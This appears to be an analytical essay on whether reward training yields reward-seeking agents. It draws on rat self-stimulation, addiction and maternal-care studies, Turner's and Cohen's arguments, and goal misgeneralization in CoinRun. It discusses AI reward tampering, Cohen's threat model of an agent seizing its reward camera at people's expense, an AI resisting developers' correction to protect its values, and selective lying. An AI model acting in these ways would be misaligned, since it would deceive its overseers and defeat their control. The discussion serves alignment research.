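James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident, at McGill University in Montreal, that rats will seek electrical stimulation of the brain. Olds was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain while it wandered around an open enclosure. He noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats would work to stimulate their own brains. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for current up to 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. The response depended heavily on the electrode's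 position. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36, avoided stimulation at 11 and showed neither response at the rest.

In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press a lever for food for one hour a day, then added a second lever that gave brain stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so much that they starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, further forward in the brain, kept eating enough to live.

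The rats had only an hour to get both food and stimulation, so this experiment doesn't prove that animals prefer pleasure to survival, as people often claim. When Valenstein and Beer gave rats round-the-clock access to both in 1964, the rats kept eating and sleeping between bouts of pressing. The current may also have acted on the starving rats much as food does. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when this region was stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. Depriving the animals of food often made them press much more. A hungry rat at the lever would then be getting part of the reward for eating without becoming any less hungry, so it would have no reason to stop.

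On this reading, the rats kept following their reward signal after an experimenter separated it from food, as manufacturers did with sweetness. Their behaviour doesn't show that they had a general goal of obtaining reward. After a break, many rats with electrodes won't start pressing again until the experimenter gives them a free pulse. An animal that remembered the stimulation and had it as a goal shouldn't need a free pulse to start.

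### Patients who controlled their own electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients. In 1972 he and Charles Moan described a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, who had epilepsy and severe depression. When they gave him a button that stimulated his septal area, he pressed it between about 900 and 1,500 times in a session. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested when they disconnected him.

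Heath and Moan were trying to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women, and they arranged for a prostitute to visit him. They were treating something that isn't an illness, and it is doubtful how freely a psychiatric patient in his position could consent. The case is also poor evidence because it concerns one man, there was no comparison with a disconnected button, and the people who recorded his reactions hoped for a particular result.

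People who press a button frequently don't necessarily enjoy it, either. Another of Heath's patients, described in 1963, pressed one button most often, though it irritated him. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing in the hope of recovering it. Berridge, who ran the experiment with the salt lever, has argued that electrodes like B-19's may make people want more stimulation without making them enjoy it much.

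*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She had suffered chronic pain for more than a decade and had tried many drugs for it, according to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report on what followed. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She later had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

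At times she begged to have her access to the stimulator limited, but each time she soon demanded it back. The stimulation had therefore not replaced her other wants, at least not permanently, because she still wanted to stop and could act on that wish for a while.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case established a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. That is reasonable, but a single patient in chronic pain can't show how often such addiction happens. Surgeons have since implanted stimulators in many thousands of people, mostly for movement disorders, and have reported few such cases. Most of those patients have electrodes in other places and can't turn up the current whenever they like, so their experience doesn't show how often it would happen in patients like Portenoy's.

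### Saccharin, cocaine and company

Drugs allow a better comparison, because experimenters can offer the same animal a choice between a drug and something else. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave 43 rats eight choices a day between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Before choosing, the rats could try each lever twice, and from the seventh day they nearly always did, so they knew what both delivered. The rats reliably preferred saccharin from the second day, and by the end 94 per cent of them preferred it.

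Other rats that could get only cocaine learned to prefer the cocaine lever to one that did nothing, so the drug did reward them. Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference for saccharin in the rats that had both options. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half of what would cause convulsions, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and increased the number of lever presses needed for either reward from two to eight. None of these changes reversed the preference, and requiring more presses strengthened it. Rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine.

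Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and their intake rose from about 7 milligrams a day to 26. When saccharin became available, they too came to prefer it, and after ten days none still preferred cocaine.

This result is a problem for one popular account of addiction. As an animal comes to expect a reward, its prediction error δ normally shrinks to zero. In 2004 David Redish proposed that a drug like cocaine adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

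δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error can then never fall below D. If D is 1 and the step size is 0.5, every dose raises the value of whatever preceded it by at least 0.5. A hundred doses would raise it by at least 50, and it would eventually exceed the value of any natural reward. Yet the heaviest users in the experiment, who were taking roughly a hundred times the standard dose every day, gave up most of their cocaine for sweet water.

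To measure the difference in value, the follow-up study *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* made rats work up to 16 times as hard for sweet water as for cocaine, until they chose each equally often. Even among the heaviest users, fewer than 15 per cent went on choosing cocaine. The review *Sugar addiction*, however, argues from other experiments that rodents' motivation for sucrose is less robust than for cocaine or heroin. The choice also depends on the drug. When Lenoir's group gave rats long access to heroin, many more of them came to choose the drug over saccharin.

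Saccharin is itself an easy pleasure because it triggers a reward for sugar without supplying any, so these rats chose one shortcut over another. Social contact is a better example of an ordinary good. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that had learned to take heroin or methamphetamine choose between the drug and a minute with another rat. The rats nearly always chose the other rat, even if they had met the researchers' criteria for addiction. They went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the social contact or punished them for choosing it.

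So animals do not always choose a drug that acts directly on the brain's reward system over rewards that arrive through the senses. But the rats may have found saccharin or company more rewarding than cocaine, in which case they were still choosing the larger reward. To show that an animal cares about something other than reward, an experimenter would need to know how rewarding each option was without inferring it from the animal's choice.

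### Choosing an imaginary life

People can at least answer questions about such a choice. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted without their knowing it wasn't real. He expected people to refuse, because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) wondered whether people were just attached to the life they already had. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine and could now leave.

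| Life outside the machine | Share who would stay inside |
|---|---|
| Not described | 46% |
| A prisoner in a high-security prison | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If the students had cared about reality above all, few would have stayed, even to avoid prison. If they had cared only about pleasant experiences, more should have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that a preference for the status quo explains much of why people refuse the machine in Nozick's version.

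Dan Weijers (2014) found that about 84 per cent of people refused to plug into an experience machine in a scenario close to Nozick's. Some of their reasons were unrelated to a preference for real life, such as a fear that the machine would break down. When he asked people to choose for a stranger who was already used to both kinds of life, which removed most of the effect of familiarity, the answers split almost evenly.

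These surveys suggest that many people value something besides how their lives feel, but they don't support the claim that nearly everyone does. The respondents also didn't have to live with what they chose.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner thinks that training by reward usually won't produce a system that pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He argues that people expect such agents partly because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant, though in the algorithm it is a number that determines how the network changes.

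A common family of training methods, *policy gradients*, uses an update of this kind:

Δθ ∝ R ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction of change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. After the agent acts, the update moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward R. The update has no term for actions the agent didn't take, however much reward they would have earned.

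Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Its network probably represents rubbish and bins while it works, so training strengthens its tendency to act on them. Training would strengthen a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce the behaviour. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be might gradually come to care about reward itself. Turner considers this possible, but he expects most agents to learn to care about other things first.

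If that robot later finds out about a button that triggers its reward, it can predict that pressing it would train it to press the button again and neglect the rubbish. Its goal is to put the rubbish in the bin, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading for the same reason, because they care about things like dogs and would stop caring about them if they wireheaded. He argues that a learner certain to find the most rewarding behaviour would have to travel across the world to try cocaine, but real learners don't explore everything. He recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, as parents keep cocaine away from babies.

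Turner has since narrowed the argument. He wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He later corrected this because policy gradients change how likely an action is in a given situation, but don't always strengthen the computations behind it. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns agents trained by policy gradients without a model of the world.

He also concedes that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it a little. He thinks most people, unless they were hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, that preference brings them slightly closer to being reward optimizers.

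### A button the robot has never pressed

Suppose binning the rubbish earns the robot 1 point a round, and pressing the button earns 10. The network has one adjustable score for each action and converts the two scores into probabilities with softmax. Training starts with a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button, and the step size is 0.5.

Each time the robot bins the rubbish, the update slightly lowers the odds of pressing the button, by about 1 per cent at first. The 10 points don't enter the calculation. But if the robot presses the button once, the probability of pressing it next time rises from 1 per cent to about 99.5 per cent. The robot has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through 500 rounds without trying the button. Turner's argument therefore holds in this case only if the button is kept out of reach, as he advises, or if the robot can already predict the consequences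 and refuse.

A robot that plans might press the button even if it has never tried it. If it considers the next 100 rounds and knows that pressing the button means leaving the rubbish where it is, its choice depends on how it evaluates each plan.

| What the robot values | 100 rounds of binning | 100 rounds of pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of reward | 100 | 1,000 | Press |
| Rubbish in the bin | 100 | 0 | Bin |
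| Rubbish in the bin, plus 0.2 for each point of reward | 120 | 200 | Press |

The second robot is Turner's. The third cares five times as much about a piece of binned rubbish as about a point of reward, but it presses the button because the button gives so many points. With these numbers, it would press if it valued a point at more than one-ninth of a piece of rubbish. If the button gave 1,001 points a round, it would press if it valued a point at just over one-thousandth of a piece. Turner expects capable agents to have some weak interest in reward. A weak interest isn't safe in itself, but it might be safe if it levels off as reward increases, or if no button gives much more reward than doing the task.

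Engineers can deliberately build a planner like the second robot. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes such a design.

If an agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, including futures in which it has changed that function, it gains nothing by rewriting the function. It could still feed false information to the sensors that supply the function's inputs.

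### A camera pointed at a box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent that picks its actions to maximise reward would take control of whatever supplies the reward, even if its operators never rewarded it by mistake. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

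1. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. Its experience fits both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched.
2. An agent without a strong built-in preference for one explanation will consider both plausible.
3. It can test them cheaply by putting a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera.
4. The reward follows the paper, so from then on the agent plans to control what the camera sees.
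5. It can always make the camera a little safer by using more energy to protect it, and people need that energy to live.

The third step addresses Turner's point about untried actions. This agent presses its button as an experiment, because it is uncertain what earns reward and values finding out. Bill Hibbard describes a related result in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), where he compares Olds and Milner's rats to idealised agents that could use a "delusion box" to increase the reward they observed. Ring and Orseau, who studied these agents in 2011, showed that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to use the box.

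Both arguments assume an agent that selects its actions to maximise reward, and Turner doubts that training will produce one. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to learn this from something it observes, such as the score. It could then tamper with whatever it treats as evidence about its goal. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

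Cohen allows an exception for an agent whose training leaves it almost certain that only the real task counts, such as one trained narrowly to win at chess. This narrows the dispute to whether an agent treats its goals as guesses. Turner's robot has learned to want rubbish in the bin and doesn't treat that as a guess, whereas Cohen's agent treats every goal as one it should revise when the reward changes. Training on many different tasks, with feedback that continues during the work, seems more likely to produce an agent like Cohen's.

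Paul Christiano made a related objection to Turner. He expects a system that understands the world well to score higher by choosing the actions it predicts will be rewarded than by just trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should gradually favour the first approach. This requires training to include cases where the two approaches earn different rewards. For example, if a system earns a point for each piece of rubbish it bins and for nothing else, neither approach has an advantage.

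Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain explained the salt-starved rats, takes a position between them. He would weaken Turner's claim that agents won't try to maximise reward to say that they won't necessarily try. An agent whose early successes all bring reward might come to want success, reward or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants success and learns about the button only once it understands its own situation, it may well avoid the button. Byrnes compares it to someone who wants lots of raspberries to get eaten and so avoids drugs that would make him stop caring about raspberries.

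He thinks the timing of the updates matters too. That comparison fits an agent that learns as it goes along, as people do. An agent that is updated only after each episode might reason differently. If it wants its liking for raspberries to survive training, it has a reason to earn as much reward as possible, even if it doesn't value reward itself, because the update would then strengthen the liking along with everything else.

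### What people's refusal can show

Most people never try cocaine or heroin. This fits Turner's view that people value other things more than reward, but someone who wanted only to maximize their lifetime reward could also refuse. They would have heard about withdrawal, lost jobs and early deaths, and could reasonably expect the drug to leave them with less reward overall. Since both views predict refusal, refusal is weak evidence for either.

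A better test would offer people more reward over their whole lives in exchange for everything else they care about. No known drug offers that. The experience machine would, but it is hypothetical, and people's answers to surveys about it depend heavily on how researchers word the question.

In an American survey that James Anthony and colleagues reported in 1994, about 23 per cent of people who had ever used heroin had at some time been dependent on it. The figure for cocaine was about 17 per cent. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only a small minority were addicted again in their first year at home. The robot's jump from 1 per cent to 99.5 per cent after a single press is therefore a poor model of what usually happens to people. Other rewards and goals continue to matter to them, as company did to Venniro's rats.

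A rat could not know what the current would do before it first pressed the lever, whereas people usually hear about a drug's effects before they can take it. The rats therefore show what can happen when a learner discovers a direct route to reward by accident. A capable AI could be in the same position as the people, since it may have read about how developers train systems like it.

Foresight would help such an AI keep whatever goals it had, including bad ones. Quintin Pope suggested in a comment on Turner's essay that an AI would probably want to control the reward button even if it had no interest in reward, to stop anyone from using the button to change its values. An AI that refused to wirehead to protect its values might also resist its developers' attempts to correct it.

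The fear of being changed is less relevant to an AI whose training is over. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning while they act, whereas an agent with a training cut-off does not. Pressing a reward button would not change that agent's parameters, so it could not become addicted the way a rat can, and it would have no reason to avoid the button for fear of losing its goals.

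## Parental care and concern for others

Rats addicted to heroin will usually give up a dose to spend a minute with another rat, and human parents make much greater sacrifices for their children. People who are hopeful about AI cite this concern for others more often than any other human example. It is also the basis of Turner and Pope's proposal to study how people come to care about things like dogs and diamonds.

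### Minds that already want diamonds

The diamonds come from a puzzle in alignment theory about how to build an AI that makes as many real diamonds as it can. A diamond is easy to define, so the puzzle isolates the problem of directing an AI's goal at something in the world. The AI might fool the sensors that count its diamonds, or lose track of what a diamond is when it learns new physics. Theorists had often started from idealised mathematical agents that nobody can build. Turner came to think this was the wrong place to start, because some people already care about diamonds. There must be a true explanation of how those people came to care, but there may be no such explanation for an idealised agent.

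He imagines an alien visitor whose species builds computers out of protein, and some of these computers have ended up with human values. Alignment researchers would urgently want to know how the aliens did it, even if the machines looked messy. People are such machines, although nobody set out to give them their values.

Turner wants to know which rewards a person received, how often, and which concepts the person had already learned. Someone who understood this process well enough could alter it to get a machine with different goals. Turner doesn't argue that, because people and dogs mostly turn out well, AI probably will too.

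Turner and Pope have proposed a rough account of the process. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After many such events, thoughts of the friend influence the person's decisions in similar situations. Turner and Pope call this kind of influence a *shard*.

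One reader compared the argument to pointing out that atomic nuclei contain a lot of untapped energy, which is no use without a way to extract it. A defender answered that physicists have worked hard on nuclear energy, while hardly anyone has studied people for this purpose. Another critic doubted that anyone values diamonds for what they are made of, since people may instead want a symbol of wealth because clever marketing taught them to. That objection is fair for diamonds but hardly applies to the way people value children or dogs.

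Many owners seem to care about the dog itself, not only about their own beliefs about it. Suppose one button would make your dog miserable but convince you it was happy, and another would make it happy but convince you it was miserable. Many owners would say they'd press the second. A sceptic replied that this choice still depends on what the owner expects, at the moment of choosing, to happen to the dog. But this is true of any agent that plans, including the robot that left its reward button alone to go on binning rubbish. The owner's expectation and goal are both about what happens to the dog.

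### How a rat becomes a mother

Most of the detailed evidence on how care forms comes from rodents. A female rat that has never had pups usually avoids them and may kill and eat newborns. In 1967 Jay Rosenblatt showed that exposure to pups could lead such females to care for them without the hormones of pregnancy, and that it worked on males too. Experimenters usually keep foster pups with the adult, replacing them daily, until the adult starts carrying them to a nest, licking them and crouching over them.

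New rat mothers show maternal behavior as soon as their young are born, while females that have never given birth take six or seven days on average, according to Moltz, Lubin and colleagues (1970) in *Hormonal induction of maternal behavior in the ovariectomized nulliparous rat*. Hormone injections shorten the wait, according to *Failure in the mother-young communication in domestic mammals*, and *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* reports how long young females and males take.

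| Rat | Time with pups before it cares for them |
|---|---|
| New mother | none |
| Female aged 20 days | 1 day |
| Adult female without ovaries or uterus, given hormones | about 2 days |
| Adult female without ovaries or uterus, no hormones | 5–7 days |
| Adult male | 7 days |

Hormones therefore speed up a change that exposure to pups can produce on its own, and experience then sustains it. A mother that spends a few hours with her pups after birth is still responsive to pups 25 days after experimenters take the litter away.

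Exposure to pups doesn't always lead virgin rats to care for them. In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, virgin rats lived with pups from the pups' birth and still didn't care for them eight or nine days later. One possible reason is that these pups grew older, whereas the earlier experimenters kept supplying young ones.

Mice learn faster. *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* reports that ten virgin females took an average of 402 seconds to bring scattered pups back to the nest on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third. Biological mothers took 67 seconds on the first day and foster mothers 57, so after two days of practice the virgins were almost as fast as the mothers had been at the start.

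Reward seems to drive this learning. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes experiments in which virgin mice's dopamine neurons fired most during contact with a pup, then fired less as the mice got better at retrieving pups. A reward prediction error should shrink in the same way as the reward becomes expected. When experimenters briefly silenced the neurons during contact, the mice retrieved pups less well afterwards.

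But the reward does not create care from nothing. Jamieson and Kohl describe two groups of neurons that suppress each other, one promoting care and the other promoting attacks on pups. Male mice with no sexual experience normally attack pups, but they care for them instead if experimenters remove the organ that detects scents on contact. Their brains already contained the circuits for care, and the scent had been suppressing them.

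*Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that more than 90 per cent of ordinary male mice kill any pups they meet in the first four days after mating, yet 80 to 90 per cent of the same males later behave like parents. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so pups that a male meets just after mating can't come from that mating.

Turner and Pope can point to the rodents as an example of care that reward helps to shape within a lifetime. But the rodents are a poor guide to what reward would do in a learner without brain circuits for parenting, because a week with pups can have a large effect on an adult when natural selection has already prepared its brain for parenthood.

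### Pups or cocaine

Experimenters can measure how much a mother wants her pups by making her choose between them and a drug. In a *place-preference* test, they repeatedly put an animal in one compartment with one reward and in another with a different reward. Then they remove both rewards and see which compartment the animal spends more time in.

In *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, Mattson and colleagues (2001) gave mother rats three pups in one compartment and an injection of cocaine (10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight) in the other. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the pups' compartment, but those tested after 10 or 16 days preferred the cocaine compartment.

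The test measures what attracts a mother when her pups are absent, so it shows little about how she treats them when they are present. When the same research group repeated it at day 10 with better controls, the mothers split into two groups of similar size, each preferring a different compartment, and both groups cared for their pups equally well. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that a mother's love fades within two days.

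The result also depends on the dose. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, used only 1 milligram per kilogram, because they wanted the mothers to divide fairly evenly between cocaine and a litter of eight pups. On the eighth day, just before the test, they numbed a small area of the prefrontal cortex in some of the mothers. Numbing either of two neighbouring areas made the preferences lopsided, in opposite directions:

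| Area numbed | Mothers tested | Preferred the pups' compartment | Preferred the cocaine compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic | 7 | 71% | 0% |
| Infralimbic | 9 | 0% | 78% |

The remaining mothers had no clear preference. In separate tests, mothers chose between pups and an empty compartment, or between cocaine and a saline injection. Numbing either area did not change these choices, so the mothers still wanted both pups and cocaine. The numbing affected which they preferred when they had to choose between the two.

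Numbing the infralimbic area also disrupted care in the home cage. None of the seven mothers tested this way gathered all eight of her scattered pups, and three of them retrieved none. They spent most of the half-hour eating, drinking or resting elsewhere. A mother can therefore remain attracted to her pups and still neglect them. The groups were small and the treatment was drastic, but an AI that cared about people to some extent could likewise treat them badly if its other goals usually took priority.

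Female rats can want pups in this sense without having given birth. In *Behavioral and neuroanatomical substrates contributing to motivation in the postpartum female rat*, Seip found that virgin females with only brief exposure to pups preferred the pups' compartment as strongly as highly motivated mothers did. Temporarily shutting down the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, abolished mothers' preference for pups but left virgins' preference for cocaine intact.

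### Adoptive parents and people born blind

Adoptive parents care for a child without the pregnancy, birth and shared genes that usually come with parenthood. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared how much money, time and attention American parents gave to children in their first year of school. Adoptive couples gave more than any other kind of family, but they were also richer and better educated on average. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, adoptive couples gave about as much as couples raising their biological children.

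Kyle Gibson (2009) compared adopted and biological children within the same families, which removes most differences between households. The parents had given the adopted children more help, apparently because those children had more problems.

Adoptive parents are an unusual group, because they wanted a child badly enough to go through a long process and an agency approved them. Step-parents, by contrast, may have wanted a partner rather than a child. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that young children living with a step-parent were at much higher risk of serious abuse than those living with two biological parents, though most step-parents never harm a child. Together these findings suggest that people can become devoted to a child without a genetic tie, but that living with a child isn't enough to guarantee devotion.

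Turner suggests blindness from birth as another natural experiment. People born blind can't receive any innate rewards that depend on seeing a smile, yet as far as he can tell, they care about others as much as anyone does. He infers that people would still come to care about one another if their innate rewards were somewhat different. He also thinks a blind person's idea of other people probably forms in a different part of the brain than a sighted person's does, which would make it even harder for the genome to attach care to that idea directly.

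This is an impression, not a measured result. In 2009 Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe found that adults born blind use the same brain regions as sighted people when they think about what someone else believes, but understanding a person's beliefs isn't the same as caring about that person.

Even if Turner is right, blindness removes only one source of social reward. Blind babies smile at their mother's voice, and they can feel her touch. Jamieson and Kohl report that rats deprived of one sense respond to their pups almost normally, but that losing two or more seriously disrupts their care. The rats' remaining senses made up for the missing one, and the same may be true of blind people. Their kindness would then show that the human reward system has redundancy, not that its details are unimportant.

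### People who don't come to care

Psychopathy is the main counterexample to the idea that ordinary experience reliably produces concern for others. People with it, perhaps one adult in a hundred, feel little guilt and are largely unmoved by other people's distress. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied callousness in about 3,700 pairs of British twins aged seven. They estimated that genes accounted for two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, and found no effect of the home the twins shared. The estimate doesn't show what the genes do, and they might blunt fear rather than sympathy. But it suggests that a small innate difference can prevent a child from developing concern for others in a home where other children develop it.

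Byrnes thinks care depends on specific innate social drives. He sketches how innate circuits like the one in his account of the salt-starved rats could produce sympathy:

1. Crude innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of people. The brain uses them to learn to recognise when it is thinking about a person.
2. Predictors that have learned to anticipate one's own pain also respond weakly to the sight of someone else about to be hurt.
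3. An innate circuit combines the two signals. If the other person counts as a friend, their distress is unpleasant and their happiness is rewarding.

A toy version of the last step is a reward of f × e, where e is how well the other person seems to be doing and f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If the other person's state improves from −2 to 3, the reward rises by 5 for a friend with f = 1 and falls by 5 for an enemy with f = −1. Byrnes thinks one circuit may produce both compassion and spite. Someone who copied that circuit into a machine would have to control which people the machine classified as enemies.

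On this view, an AI that learned as a brain does but had no such drives would be like a person with severe psychopathy, however kindly its makers treated it. Nobody has confirmed the circuit in people, and Byrnes presents it as a hypothesis. Turner and Pope also start from crude innate rewards, so they disagree with Byrnes less than it seems. Some sympathetic readers infer that because a few simple rewards plus culture made people kind, many other simple rewards would do the same. Psychopathy counts against this inference, since it appears in people who share most of the usual rewards and the same culture.

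There is evidence that such people can represent another person's pain without being moved by it. Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands being caressed or hurt. Their brains responded less than other people's did. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. An accurate description of a victim's feelings is therefore little evidence that an AI cares about the victim, because an AI that didn't care would probably describe them accurately too.

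### When one side has all the power

The objection that human kindness depends on roughly equal power has some merit. Someone who mistreats their neighbours risks retaliation. A person who had learned since childhood that they could settle any conflict by destroying the other side might be much less kind. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many feel little concern for foreigners or enemies.

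Parental care is a strong reply to part of this objection, because parents look after a newborn baby even though it has no power to retaliate. But selection favored this care, since parents whose babies died passed on fewer of their genes. Human survival would not affect an AI's training in this way.

Vegans are a better example, because the chickens they care about are neither relatives nor threats. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 1 per cent of Americans called themselves vegan and 4 per cent vegetarian, though some of them have reasons unrelated to animals. One vegan answered the objection by pointing out that developers have to make only one artificial mind kind to the weak, not a whole civilisation, and could start by finding out how the people who already care came to do so. Pope also finds the variation between people encouraging, because if people with similar brains treat animals so differently,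 researchers may be able to identify the cause and strengthen it.

The same variation shows that the ordinary human process does not reliably produce concern for others. If a modest difference in upbringing or temperament can make someone care about chickens, a modest mistake in training might leave an AI indifferent to people. Some rulers have been benevolent, but nobody would choose a ruler at random and count on benevolence. One proposal is to train simulated agents with very different amounts of computing power and test whether the stronger ones stay cooperative.

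### The cheapest way to seem like a friend

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace some human friendliness to the small size of the genome. They argue that our ancestors needed to look like good friends to survive. A few genes can't encode a complete guide to deception, so the simplest way to make a creature look like a friend was to make it one. Our ancestors also had to appear honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe.

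A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose a creature gains 1 from a successful lie and loses 10 from a discovered one. If it is right 80 per cent of the time when it judges a lie to be safe, each such lie gains it 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, on average, so it does better to be honest always. At 95 per cent accuracy the average is 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, and it does better to lie selectively. Selective lying becomes the better strategy at about 91 per cent accuracy. Selection would favour a plain dislike of lying in poor judges, and their descendants might inherit that dislike even if they are better judges.

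A network trained by gradient descent has room for many special cases, so it could learn to sound friendly in each kind of conversation without any general concern for the people it talks to. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't expect developers to produce human kindness in AIs by training them in an artificial tribe of hunter-gatherers. They argue that even rerunning evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results, and that biologists may still be missing some essential cause of the original results.

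Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that the genome's size can't be the whole explanation, since most evolved species lack human friendliness. Lions, for example, often kill other lions' cubs. Male mice are harder to reconcile with the argument. The mouse genome is nearly as large as the human one, and it can make a male kill pups just after mating but care for pups later. A small genome can evidently make kindness conditional if the condition is simple enough. The argument works better for human honesty, because the occasions when lying is safe are numerous and hard to specify.

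A language model's training also differs from human evolution in its task. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to shutting someone in a box with trillions of example conversations between aliens and making them predict what comes next. They could learn to predict what friendly aliens say without becoming friendly, just as they could learn to predict what drunk aliens say without getting drunk. This is a good argument that prediction doesn't require kindness, but a weaker one that a trained model will lack it. A model in use also produces the friendly replies, and the mechanism that produces them might work much as concern does in people.

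Human care therefore shows that a learner can come to value a creature that has no power over it, but it gives developers no method for producing such care. Developers who follow Byrnes would have to program social drives that nobody yet understands. Developers who train language models start with a system that has already been trained on a great deal of text about lies, inspections and how people get caught. By the time they reward it for honesty, it may already be good at judging when a lie is safe. To follow the order in which our ancestors acquired these traits, they would have to instil honesty before the model understood deception, but it learns about both from the same text.

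## The same question tested on artificial learners

AI researchers can train copies of one network in different ways and compare the results, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice with different rewards. The animal and human cases suggest four outcomes to look for, and more than one could occur in the same system.

| Outcome | Case that suggests it | Sign of it in a machine |
|---|---|---|
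| It pursues a proxy in new conditions | Contraception, beetles on bottles | It stays skilful but passes up what earned reward in training |
| It treats a means as an end | Mill's miser | It keeps collecting something that has become useless |
| It pursues reward itself | Rats pressing a lever for current | It does whatever it believes its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes |
| It stays attached to the intended goal | Parents, dog owners | It does what its developers want even when it believes the grader rewards something else |

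Each row has at least one case that supports it, so someone who favours the comparison with biology could claim success whatever the tests found. The cases help predict what machines will do only if they also show when to expect each outcome.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstrations of a trained network competently pursuing the wrong goal. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

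The agent also picked up many coins by accident, because they lay in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view to its left.

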